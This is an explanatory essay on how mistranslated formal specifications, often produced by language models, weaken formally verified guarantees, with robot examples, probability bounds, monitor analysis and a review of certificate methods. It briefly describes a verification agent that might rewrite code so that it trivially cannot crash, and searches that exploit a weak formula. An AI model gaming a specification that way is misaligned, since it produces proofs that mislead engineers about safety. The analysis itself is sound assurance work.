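# How the chance of a mistranslated specification lowers confidence in a formally verified guarantee

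## What a proof guarantees when a machine wrote the specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system matches a written description of how it should behave. The proof covers every input the description allows, whereas testing covers only some of them. Engineers use formal verification where failures could do serious harm, as in operating-system kernels, flight control and heart pacemakers.

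Every verification involves a requirement and a specification. The requirement states, usually in ordinary language, what people want the system to do or avoid. The specification restates the requirement as a formula in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can check a proof about it. A few specialists used to translate requirements into specifications, but increasingly this is done by a large language model and any software around it, together called the translator here.

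Automated verification is attractive because it can save human labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took roughly twenty person-years. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare that effort with OSS-Verify, a pipeline from Anthropic and the company Theorem in which a language-model agent wrote machine-checked proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. If a model also writes the formal specification, a correct proof can establish a property other than the one people wanted.

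### A robot that stops too late

Take the requirement "whenever an obstacle is detected, the robot stops within two steps", where a step is one cycle of reading the sensors and setting the motors. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for such requirements, describes runs: endless sequences of states, one per step. Two symbols are enough here. *Obstacle* is true at each step where the sensor reports something in the way, and *stopped* is true at each step where the robot is at rest. The logic then adds operators for time:

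- G p, "always": p holds now and at every later step.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step, however late.
- X p, "next": p holds at the next step.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

With these the requirement becomes

G (obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ X X stopped))

Whenever there is an obstacle, the robot is at rest at that step or at one of the next two. The arrow means "if … then" and is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

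If the requirement continued "and stays stopped until the way is clear", it would use the "until" operator. The formula *stopped* U *clear* also requires the way to become clear eventually, which a robot facing a wall cannot guarantee. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, therefore uses a "weak until" wherever the intent is only to rule out bad behavior. The weak form is also true if the first condition, here *stopped*, holds forever.

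Robotics requirements often have a trigger and a deadline. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes the deadline as a particularly common pattern, and one of its examples has an obstacle as the trigger and a single round as the deadline. A rule in *ROVER* (2025) gives a small wheeled robot 50 timesteps to move away once it comes within half a meter of an obstacle. Researchers already use language models to translate such requirements. The opening example in *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) begins "Whenever the robot detects an obstacle within 1 meter".

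Now suppose the translator returns

G (obstacle → F stopped)

In English, the formula means that whenever there is an obstacle, the robot eventually stops. It omits the deadline, which is easy to miss at a glance. A controller satisfies the formula if it reacts to an obstacle by starting a ten-step countdown, unless one is already running, and applies the brakes permanently when the countdown ends. The proof is short. At any step with an obstacle, either the robot is already at rest or a countdown is running with at most ten steps left, so *stopped* will be true within ten steps, which is enough to satisfy "eventually".

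If this robot moves one meter per step and its sensor reaches four meters, it detects a wall four meters away at step 0 and hits it at step 4, with the countdown still running. A controller that met the requirement would have stopped the robot by step 2, two meters short of the wall. The proof about the countdown controller contains no mistake, and a proof checker would correctly accept it.

Testing against the wrong formula would not help either. A three-step log that shows an obstacle at step 0 and the robot still moving at steps 0, 1 and 2 is enough to establish a violation of the correct formula. Lim and colleagues use the established term "bad prefix" for a finite piece of a run that already establishes a violation. Properties with bad prefixes are safety properties. The mistranslation is a liveness property, which has no bad prefixes, because the robot might still stop after the log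 ends, however long the log is. *SafeManip* deals with this by attaching an explicit timeout to every "eventually".

The same gap occurs in ordinary software. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list, paired with a specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification. Lim and colleagues built a small file-reading library with a bug that appears only on the second read. A specification that covers a single read can be proved for every input up to 64 megabytes, but a client that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte buffer reads 16 bytes past the end of the buffer.

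### Too weak, too strong, incomparable

Let R be the set of runs that the requirement allows, S the set that the specification allows, and M the set that the modeled system can produce. A proof establishes that M lies inside S, but people want M to lie inside R. The two are equivalent if S and R are the same set. If S and R differ, the translation is wrong in one of three directions.

| Formula written for the robot | Direction | A run it wrongly permits | A run it wrongly forbids |
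|---|---|---|---|
| G (obstacle → F stopped) | too weak | the robot stops ten steps after detection | none |
| G (obstacle → stopped) | too strong | none | the robot stops one step after detection |
| G (stopped → obstacle) | incomparable | the robot detects an obstacle and never stops | the robot stops to recharge on an empty floor |

A proof against a too-strong specification still guarantees the requirement, because if M lies inside S and S lies inside R, then M lies inside R. The proof even guarantees more than people asked for. However, a sound design may fail verification, or the specification may be so strict that no buildable robot can pass. Too-weak and incomparable specifications are the harmful translation errors, because each permits some run that the requirement forbids, and the system can produce that run even when the proof is valid.

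A robot controller that stops within one step, as the English sentence requires, also satisfies the weaker formula, so a harmful translation error does not by itself make the robot dangerous. Much depends on who built the system and from which text. An engineer who read the English sentence will probably write a controller that brakes at once, but an automated search for any controller that satisfies the formula is not constrained by the English requirement. For a related reason, OSS-Verify penalized changes to the verified code, so that the agent would not rewrite a program until it trivially could not crash.

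Whether a translation error makes a formula too strong or too weak is easy to misjudge, because it depends on where in the formula the error occurs. Dropping a condition from the right of the arrow weakens the formula, while dropping one from the left strengthens it, since the requirement then applies more often. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) prints two aerospace requirements that GPT-4o mistranslated, one too strongly and one too weakly. In the first, a navigation system in valid mode must eventually output one of four computation types. GPT-4o left out "eventually", so its formula is too strong because it requires the output at once.

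The second requirement is that the system use a weighted average of two sensor modules *unless* it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o turned the two exceptions into extra conditions on the left of the arrow. Its formula therefore requires the average only at steps where dual mode is on and neither exception holds, so the requirement lapses if the dual-mode signal drops out for even a moment. Under the reference formula, the requirement, once triggered, lasts until one of the exceptions occurs. Every run that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula, but not the reverse, so GPT-4o's formula is too weak. (The reference is itself odd, because it uses the ordinary "until", which asserts that one of the exceptions will happen, and "unless" does not.) Ma and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for results like this, which have valid syntax but the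 wrong meaning.

Most lists of translation errors sort them by cause, which doesn't show whether an error made the specification too weak or too strict. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, inspected 450 formulas from six language models and recorded, among other faults, 32 cases of missing logic, which could have either effect. One of their categories does identify harmful errors, the 23 cases in which the formula could be true although the requirement was violated. In their example, a rule allows manual override except under two named conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote, in effect, "if neither condition holds, override is allowed". The rule was meant to restrict override when either condition holds, but the formula places no limit on those cases.

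### What else has to be right

The verified guarantee is the proved statement that a model of the robot satisfies a particular formula. Users care about a different statement, the end-to-end claim that this robot, on this floor, does what the requirement asks. Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, follows the hardware verifier Avra Cohn in describing verification as a relation between two models, one of the device and one of the designers' intentions. Neither model completely captures what it represents.

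Everything that must be right, without proof, for the guarantee to support the claim makes up the trusted base. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) traces the idea to John Rushby's work on computer security in 1981. For the robot, in order from intention to metal, it contains:

1. The requirement. Two steps must be soon enough. At three meters per step, a robot with a four-meter sensor can obey the rule to the letter and still hit the wall.
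2. The translation. The formula must mean what the requirement means. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, describes this step as critical because the proof assumes it went well.
3. The link between symbols and the world. *Obstacle* is a bit that sensor software sets, and a glass door may leave it unset. *Stopped* may record a command to the motors while the wheels still roll. In *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, "Upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall stop its motion" became a formula with an immediate response. The study adds that "immediate" belongs to the formula's discrete time and does not establish zero delay in the physical robot.
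4. The model of the system and its environment. The proof concerns a mathematical description of code, processor and devices. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of boot code that the proof takes as correct. In a verification of the xv6 kernel with AI agents, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the researchers wrote their own models of the disk, the serial port and power loss. They validated the execution model with conformance tests, which cannot cover every case.
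5. The proof checker. Some checkers are compact enough for people to read. Other verification tools run to hundreds of thousands of lines and, as Bugrara complains, often output a bare yes or no.
6. The hardware. The chip must work as its model predicts, within its operating conditions.

Some items on this list deserve more confidence than others. The seL4 developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, since computers are very good at checking proofs. A distinction by the logician Robert Pollack, reported in *QED at Large*, explains why. A small program can settle the formal question of whether a text is a valid proof in a given formal system, but no program settles the informal question of whether the proved statement means what people take it to mean. In OSS-Verify, a typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines that hardly anyone needs to read, but a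 person still has to judge whether the theorem at the top is the right one.

A better prover does not remove the assumptions that the requirement is right, that the specification translates it correctly, and that the formal model matches the world, because each depends partly on something outside mathematics. Published lists of assumptions can make these easy to overlook. The list for the seL4 kernel begins with assembly code and hardware, while the caution that users may have expectations the proved properties do not capture appears on a separate page about the proofs.

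### A wrong requirement or a wrong translation

A wrong requirement and a mistranslated one can both send the robot into the wall, and neither invalidates the proof. But they need different remedies, and they count differently in an estimate of the translator's reliability. If the requirement allowed two steps where only one was safe, even a perfect translator would have reproduced the mistake. Amster and colleagues take up the engineer Barry Boehm's distinction between building the product right and building the right product. Machine translation adds a possible failure between the two, since people may know what they want and state it well, yet have the system proved against a different specification.

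In practice, it can be hard to say whether a formula is a mistranslation, because many requirements have no single meaning to preserve. The dressing-robot study translated corrective action "in a timely manner" as "within 30 seconds", a limit someone had to choose because the wording doesn't give one. In the running example, a robot that halts for one step and then drives into the wall satisfies the first formula above, the supposedly correct one. Whether that formula is a mistranslation depends on whether "stops" was meant to include staying stopped, and only the people who wrote the sentence can answer that. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a test item that reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". Its meaning remained unclear even with the reference formula at hand, and the study treats the failure as probably unavoidable for any translation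 method.

No program can check whether a formula is exactly equivalent to an English sentence, so researchers usually compare the formula with a second, reference formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), for instance, counts a translation as correct if it accepts exactly the same runs as the reference, which software can decide. The resulting error rate is only as reliable as the references, and it doesn't count faults in the requirements themselves.

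Suppose an engineer trusts every other part of the base and puts the chance of a harmful translation error at one in twenty. Probability theory gives a fairly clean answer to how much less confidence the end-to-end claim deserves than the proof. A separate question is where the one-in-twenty estimate could come from. Possible sources are the record of systems already verified, benchmark scores, a vendor's accuracy figure, a translator with a statistical guarantee, or a person who reads the formula and signs it off.

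## Probability theory: from a chance of error to a discounted guarantee

An engineer who puts the chance of a harmful translation error at 5%, and trusts everything else in the base, can be at least 95% confident in the end-to-end claim. If the specification permits nothing that the requirement forbids, the proof carries over to the requirement, so the claim can be false only if there is a harmful translation error. It is harder to say how often such a system would fail, what the 5% refers to, and whether that figure still holds once a proof has succeeded or when there are ten requirements instead of one.

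### Possible perfection

Safety targets for critical systems are usually probabilities, whereas a proof is all or nothing. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the best-known target, a probability of about one in a billion per hour for each way a subsystem could cause a catastrophe. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten ways each to cause a catastrophe, each of those hundred ways must be about that unlikely for the fleet to go its whole life without one. Random testing can establish failure rates down to about one in ten thousand, but testing for one in a billion could take 114,000 years. Certifiers therefore rely on evidence that the software is correct, and it isn't obvious how to turn that evidence into a failure rate.

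The link came from Bev Littlewood of City University, London. His 2000 paper, *The use of proofs in diversity arguments*, considered a complex system with a backup so simple that engineers could claim, though not with certainty, that it had no design faults. An assessor can give that claim a probability. Software is "perfect" in this sense if it will never fail, however long people use it. Rushby distinguishes perfection from correctness. Software is correct if it meets its requirements as written, but to be perfect it also needs those requirements to be the right ones. The countdown controller in the robot example is correct with respect to its formula but imperfect.

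A "demand" is an occasion on which the system has to act. For the robot, each obstacle is a demand. The law of total probability splits the chance of failure on a random demand into two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails, if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails, if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software does not fail, so the first product is zero, which leaves

P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

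If the engineer is right to trust everything else, the robot is imperfect only when the formula is harmful and the controller uses the freedom that the formula wrongly gives it. Suppose the formula has a 5% chance of being harmful, one in five controllers verified against a harmful formula breaks the requirement, and such a controller breaks it at one obstacle in a hundred. The robot then has a 1% chance of being imperfect and a one in 10,000 chance of failing at the next obstacle. The engineer can therefore be 99% confident that the robot will always obey the requirement and 99.99% confident that it will obey at the next obstacle.

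### Setting the unknown factor to one

In practice nobody knows the "one in five" or the "one in a hundred". Rushby therefore assumes the worst, that imperfect software fails on every demand. The second factor becomes 1, so the chance of failure is at most the chance of imperfection. If the engineer also assumes that a harmful formula always leads to an imperfect controller, the bound is 5%, 500 times the figure of one in 10,000.

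This is too harsh when errors in the formula are usually harmless. Rushby reports that other people found flaws in some of his formal specifications, and that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed. This is one expert's experience with specifications he wrote himself, so it's weak evidence about a language model's formulas, but in both cases a flaw matters only if the proof uses it. A weak formula also does little harm if an engineer builds the robot from the English sentence.

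The assumption is fair when something optimizes the implementation against the flawed formula. Suppose an automated search looks for the controller that delivers fastest while still satisfying "whenever there is an obstacle, the robot eventually stops". Braking slows deliveries, so the search will favor controllers that brake as late as the formula allows, and "eventually" sets no limit. Such a controller would miss the two-step deadline at almost every obstacle, and both unknown factors would be close to 1. The right discount for the same translator, with the same error rate, can therefore be 5% in one project and far less in another, depending on how the implementation was produced.

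### A frequency and a belief

"One in twenty" could describe the translator's error rate or the chance that this particular formula is wrong. Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a person's lack of knowledge about it. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair has aleatory uncertainty about the next toss. Whether the coin is fair is an epistemic question, which more tosses help to answer.

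Rushby interprets the chance of imperfection as a frequency by imagining all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is the share of that population that is perfect. For a translator, the population would be the formulas it produces for similar requirements, and the frequency would be the share that are harmful.

A particular formula, however, is already either harmful or not, so the engineer needs a degree of belief about it. That belief can start from the frequency and should then be adjusted for what is known about the case. For example, the translation of a requirement containing "unless", the word GPT-4o mishandled in Ma and colleagues' aerospace example, deserves more doubt than the translation of a short sentence with no exceptions. Engineers who agree on the frequency can still reasonably hold different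 degrees of belief about the same formula.

The frequency may itself be uncertain. Suppose an engineer thinks the translator's harmful error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. For a single formula, the engineer's probability of a harmful error is the average, 5%, the same as if the rate were known to be 5%. The uncertainty matters when the rate is multiplied by another uncertain number that varies with it. Suppose the errors would be subtle at the 1% rate, causing failure on 10% of demands, and gross at the 9% rate, causing failure on 90%. The chance of failure on a demand is then the average of 0.1% and 8.1%, or 4.1%, whereas multiplying the two averages, 5% and 50%, gives only 2.5%.

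Rushby points out that an assessor's beliefs about the two factors will probably depend on each other in this way, and that experts find it much easier to state beliefs about one quantity than about two at once. Setting the second factor to 1 avoids the problem, because then only the average chance of imperfection matters. So the assumption is useful even to an assessor who thinks it exaggerates the danger.

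### When the verified claim is itself a probability

Some verification tools prove bounds on probabilities. Suppose such a tool proves that, given the known noise in its sensor, the robot misses its deadline at no more than one obstacle in a million, and the engineer is 99% confident that the verified formula means the same as the requirement. The chance of failure then depends on both the one-in-a-million bound and the 1% chance that the formula and the requirement differ.

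Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, derive the combination by looking for the worst beliefs compatible with what an expert has said. The expert claims that the probability of failure is at most y, and has a doubt x that the claim is true. In the worst case the probability of failure is exactly y if the claim is true and exactly 1 if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then at most

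(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With the proved failure probability y at one in a million and the doubt x at 1%, this comes to 0.01000099. The engineer can claim no better than about one failure per hundred obstacles, which is ten thousand times worse than the proved figure. Halving the doubt would almost halve the total, while tightening the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would lower it by only about one part in ten thousand.

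The formula treats x and y symmetrically, but a doubt about meaning is usually much larger than a proved failure rate, so the doubt makes up most of the bound. Bishop and colleagues had in mind the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which British regulators licensed in the early 1990s. During licensing, experts could not agree that its protection software would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. At one stage people seem to have argued that, since they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat the weaker claim of one in 1,000 as true. Under the bound above, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and consider it too conservative to be of practical use by itself.

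Failure-free operation lowers the bound quickly, because a system that fails on every demand would fail on the first. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The bound is about 0.0105 before any operation and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. For the robot, the same method gives a bound of about seven in 100,000 after 50 obstacles and 1.4 in a million after 10,000.

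This requires that the demands be representative of real use and that whoever judges the results recognize every failure. The second condition is a serious restriction when the doubt is about translation. If a program checks the robot's logs against the mistranslated formula, every late stop counts as a success, and the 10,000 good results do not reduce the doubt. Someone has to compare the robot's behavior with the English requirement.

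An ordinary proof that failure never happens corresponds to y = 0, so the bound is x. If the engineer starts with a 5% doubt, 50 correctly judged successes lower the chance of failure at the next obstacle to at most about four in 10,000. They may raise confidence that the formula is right by much less. An error that has an effect at one obstacle in a million would almost certainly go undetected in 50 trials, so the engineer learns mainly that any error in the formula seldom matters under these conditions.

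### A successful proof can raise the doubt

A completed proof is some evidence that the formula was too weak, because a formula that is too weak is true of every system that satisfies the right formula, and of some systems that don't. People naturally take the proof as good news about the formula instead.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose 95% of a translator's formulas are right and 5% are harmful. A proof succeeds for 60% of the right formulas, because some systems are faulty and some proofs are too hard to find, and for 90% of the harmful ones. These percentages are illustrative. Out of 1,000 translations:

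| | Translations | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Formula right | 950 | 570 |
| Formula harmful | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 615 |

Of the 615 formulas with a proof, 45 (7.3%) are harmful. The engineer who began with a doubt of 5% should now raise it to 7.3% and use that figure in every calculation above.

A successful proof can also lower the doubt about a formula. Incomparable formulas may be hard to satisfy, because they also forbid some permitted behavior. If proofs succeeded for only 20% of the harmful formulas, the doubt after a success would fall to 1.7%. The effect depends on the ratio of the success rates for harmful and other formulas. If those rates are 90% and 60%, a success multiplies the odds that the formula is harmful by 1.5. If they are equal, the odds don't change.

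Repeated translation attempts make a false guarantee more likely when the system is faulty. If a robot breaks the requirement, the correct formula has no valid proof, so any formula that is proved must be a harmful one. Suppose a team requests a new translation after each failed proof, and the figures above apply to each attempt independently. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of producing a harmful formula and a proof of it. After 20 attempts, the chance that the team has "verified" its faulty robot is about 60%. A pipeline that retries automatically should therefore record how many formulas it discarded, because the final proof doesn't show that number.

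### Ten requirements

Real systems have many requirements, and one harmful translation error is enough to invalidate the end-to-end claim. Suppose a system has ten requirements, each with a 2% chance of a harmful error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten translations avoid one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance of at least one harmful error is therefore about 18%.

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, recalls a calculation that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1970 about programs made of many modules. If each of 1,000 independent modules has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has only about a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 modules, the chance is below 1%. Meyer uses the calculation to argue that language models need formal verification to catch their mistakes, but notes that hallucination is now a risk for specifications too. If models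 write the specifications, the chances that each one is correct multiply in the same way.

Independence is a strong assumption, but an engineer can bound the chance of error without it. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so if each of ten requirements has a 2% chance of being mistranslated, the overall chance is at most 20%. It reaches 20% only if no two errors ever occur together, and it is 2% if the errors always coincide.

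A single translator's errors are likely to fall between these two cases. Suppose the translator has a 10% chance of misunderstanding how a project uses the word "within". If it does, it has an independent 20% chance of getting each requirement wrong; otherwise it makes no mistakes. Each requirement still has a 2% chance of error overall. But the chance that a set of ten from one project contains at least one error is about 9%, roughly half what it would be if all errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in the projects that the translator misunderstood.

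The sum is the safe choice for an engineer, and it differs little from the independent figure while the total is small. It also makes it easy to set a limit for each requirement. With ten requirements, keeping the doubt about each one below 0.1% keeps the overall doubt below 1%. But with a hundred requirements at 2% each, the sum exceeds 100% and is no longer informative, while the independent figure is 87%.

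### A monitor with its own specification

Shared errors reduce the chance that a set of requirements contains any mistake, but they increase the chance of failure in a system that relies on one part to catch another's failures.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the two systems that can each shut down the Sizewell B reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect, and the other is a much simpler hard-wired system. In general, the chance that two such channels both fail can't be found by multiplying their failure rates, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of obstacles are glass doors, and two detectors each miss one glass door in ten and nothing else. Each detector misses one obstacle in 1,000, so multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss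 the same obstacle. Even if the two detectors err independently at any given door, the true figure is one in 10,000, because all the misses occur at glass doors.

Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication is valid if one of the two numbers is a chance of imperfection instead of a failure rate. Here A is the complex channel and B is the simple one, and we assume that we know both A's chance of failing on a demand and B's chance of being imperfect.

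1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of system failure is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. It therefore carries no information about whether A fails on this one, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The chance of system failure is thus at most A's failure rate times B's chance of imperfection. This bound covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Suppose the robot's main controller (A) fails at one obstacle in 1,000, and a separate monitor (B) cuts the power to the motors if the robot is still moving two steps after detecting an obstacle. The engineer has proved that the monitor satisfies its formula but thinks there is a 5% chance that the formula is harmful. The chance that the robot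 fails at a given obstacle is then at most five in 100,000, so the 5% doubt is tolerable for the monitor, though it would be alarming if the robot relied on a single channel.

The theorem would not work if "perfect" were replaced with "has a valid proof of correctness". Littlewood and Rushby consider and reject this substitution because the specification may be flawed, in which case a channel with a valid proof can still fail and the second step breaks down.

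In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the main controller fails in testing, for example, the assessor may begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the monitor less as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come from causes common to both channels, either shared mechanisms or a shared interpretation of the requirements. They collect these causes in a single probability C and assume that when a common fault exists, both channels fail. The bound becomes

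C + (1 − C) × (A's failure rate) × (B's chance of imperfection)

where the last two figures assume that there is no common fault. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B, which gives about two in 100,000. Improving A and B to one in 10,000 each would bring their product down to one in 100 million, but the total could not fall below C. They admit that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they chose a deliberately cautious value for that reason.

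Now suppose one translator wrote the formulas for both the main controller and the monitor. If it dropped the deadline from both, the controller may stop the robot too late, and the monitor, whose formula also requires only that the robot stop "eventually", will never cut the power. Every harmful error that affects both formulas belongs in C. If the monitor's 5% chance of a harmful error consists entirely of shared errors, the bound is 5%, the same as with no monitor and a thousand times the earlier figure for unshared errors. If only one harmful error in a hundred is shared, the bound is about 55 in 100,000, still eleven times the earlier figure.

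Testing the main controller helps only if the tests don't depend on the same translation. If people who had read the English requirement judged the results and saw one failure in 1,000, the controller does not fail on every demand, which removes much of C. If they used the translator's formula to identify failures, the measured rate gives no evidence about a shared misreading.

A 2005 incident shows how software requirements can be at fault. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system took its commands from whichever it rated healthier. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. Littlewood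 and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy. They recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the system's safety argument, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel, because the detailed software requirements are often wrong.

A monitor also changes which translation errors are harmless. A formula that is too strong takes more effort to prove but doesn't reduce safety, whereas a monitor with such a formula intervenes when nothing is wrong. In 1997, monitoring software on an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was stalling and had exceeded that rate. The software reset the connection, as specified, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

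### Certificates in one direction

A formula can be safe for a particular job without being equivalent to the requirement. Acar and Goldweber (2026), working at Amazon Web Services, distinguish two jobs in *Safe Autoformalization*. A formula that people enforce, as in the robot's proof, must be *sufficient*, meaning that it implies the requirement and so permits only behaviors that the requirement permits. A formula that people rely on without checking, such as an assumption about what a sensor supplier promises, must be *necessary*, meaning that the supplier's statement implies it, so it claims no more than that statement does.

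The discount could be smaller for an engineer who enforces a formula, because only the formula's sufficiency is in doubt. A formula is sufficient if satisfying it guarantees the requirement. Suppose 8% of a translator's formulas differ in meaning from their requirements, but only 3% are harmful. The relevant chance of error is then 3%. A certificate of sufficiency would reduce it further, to the chance that the certificate is wrong.

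Acar and Goldweber's method produces such certificates with a language model and a solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly. The model writes several candidate formulas for one statement. The solver works out which candidates imply which others and arranges them in a graph from stronger to weaker. A search then starts at the strong end and moves step by step toward weaker formulas. Before each step, a language model acting as an "oracle" checks only the extra cases that the weaker formula would let in, and decides whether the original statement, in its context, allows all of them. If not, the search doesn't take that step.

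In the robot example, the search might start from "stop at once". The next formula also allows a delay of one or two steps, and the oracle should accept those extra cases. The formula after that replaces the deadline with "eventually", which adds stops after the second step. The oracle should reject these, so the search ends at the right formula, with the two-step deadline. If the oracle wrongly rejected the one- and two-step delays, the robot would have to stop at once, which is needlessly strict but safe. The search can produce a harmful formula only if the oracle wrongly accepts extra cases.

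Acar and Goldweber give a machine-checked proof that if the oracle never accepts a false step, every formula the search selects is sufficient. This holds even when the candidates are poor, though the result may then be too strict or the search may return nothing. The guarantee still depends on the oracle, which is a language model reading English. For the engineer, x becomes the chance that the oracle wrongly accepted at least one step, which is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps.

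They tested the method on 64 safety properties for cloud infrastructure. For 44 of these, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared the selected formulas with the behavior of real configurations deployed on Amazon's cloud.

| How the formula was selected | Matches the expert's | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Nothing selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
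| Model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle, one question per candidate, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Search through the graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One property requires all methods in a certain web service stage to have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidates, the largest group, expressed this as "if there are any methods, they all have logging", which a stage with no methods satisfies trivially. Amazon treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation. The search through the graph kept the stronger reading, found in three candidates, that at least one method must exist and all must have logging. The third row of the table suggests that the graph itself contributes substantially, since the same model did much worse when it had to judge whole formulas instead of the differences between them.

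Zero unsafe selections in 20 is encouraging, but 20 is too few to show that x is small. If the true rate were 14%, all 20 would still be safe about one time in twenty. Acar and Goldweber also measured the oracle directly. Of the 30 steps it accepted in these cases, the solver could decide 23, and 22 of those were correct. The one error did not affect the selected formula. The error rate among the 23 is about 4%, with a 95% upper limit near 19%.

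A larger test covered 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original properties. A language model flagged 13 selections as suspect, and the researchers inspected them by hand. Three were unsafe because the oracle had accepted a false step. In the other ten, no candidate was sufficient, so the search should have returned nothing. The software still returned a formula because it takes the strongest candidates as its starting points without using the oracle to check that they are sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions and report that the method was safe on at least 149 of 152 statements, or 98%. But the software as built would have given users an insufficient formula in all 13 cases, or 8.6%. Nobody inspected the selections that the model did not flag, so the true number may be higher.

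The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, acted as oracle and flagged the suspect selections. Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that it could misread a statement in the same way in every role, which is the common cause C again. They found that the oracle gave the same answer five times out of five on 86% of the steps, but a model that consistently misreads a sentence would do that too, and the guarantee would then apply to the model's reading, not the author's. The missing check on starting points matters most where the candidates all agree. For the 44 properties with a single reading, the search started from that reading, so the oracle never judged whether it was sufficient, and the published accuracy figures cover only the other 20.

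## Records of verified systems: which trusted parts have failed

The translation is only one of the things an engineer has to trust. A simple way to keep track of them is a ledger, with one line for each trusted part, the evidence that the part is right, and the doubt that remains. For the robot it might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Trusted part | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
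| Requirement: two steps are soon enough | braking trials at full speed | 1% |
| Translation into a formula | a language model's output, unreviewed | 5% |
| Sensor and motor signals | bench tests | 1% |
| Model of the code and its surroundings | tests on the finished robot | 0.1% |
| Proof tools | a small, widely used proof checker | 0.001% |
| Hardware | the supplier's reliability data | 0.01% |

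The chance that at least one part is wrong is at most the sum of the doubts, here about 7.1%. Halving the doubt about the translation would lower that total by 2.5 percentage points, while a perfect proof checker would lower it by a thousandth of a point. A blank line means that nobody has estimated that doubt, so it can't be counted as zero, and the sum of the other doubts is no longer an upper bound.

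### Rushby's ranking

Rushby suggested figures for three of these lines in 2009. He left out software built to the wrong requirements, although he thought it was the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, because he expected verified software to consist mostly of small monitors. Their requirements would come straight from the system's safety argument, so a mistake there would discredit the whole certification, not just the software. That reasoning doesn't cover a robot whose only controller is the verified one, so the robot's ledger still needs a line for the requirement.

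Of the remaining hazards, Rushby ranked wrong formalization first. He writes that the proof may be sound and complete but not mean what people think it means. One piece of evidence came from specifications written in the formal language Z without analysis tools, some of them of industrial importance. Researchers who checked these specifications mechanically found flaws in most of them.

Incomplete analysis ranked second. For example, a team might verify an algorithm assuming exact square roots, then rewrite it by hand in C, where square roots have finite precision. Unsound provers ranked a distant third. All the major verification systems had had flaws, but Rushby knew of no false theorem that had entered wider use.

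He imagined a two-channel system with a target of about 10^-4 for the chance of imperfection in the verified channel. He thought an assessor could reach about 10^-4 for wrong formalization, about the same for incomplete analysis, and 10^-5 or less for the proof tools. These add up to about twice the target, which matters little because he meant them only as orders of magnitude.

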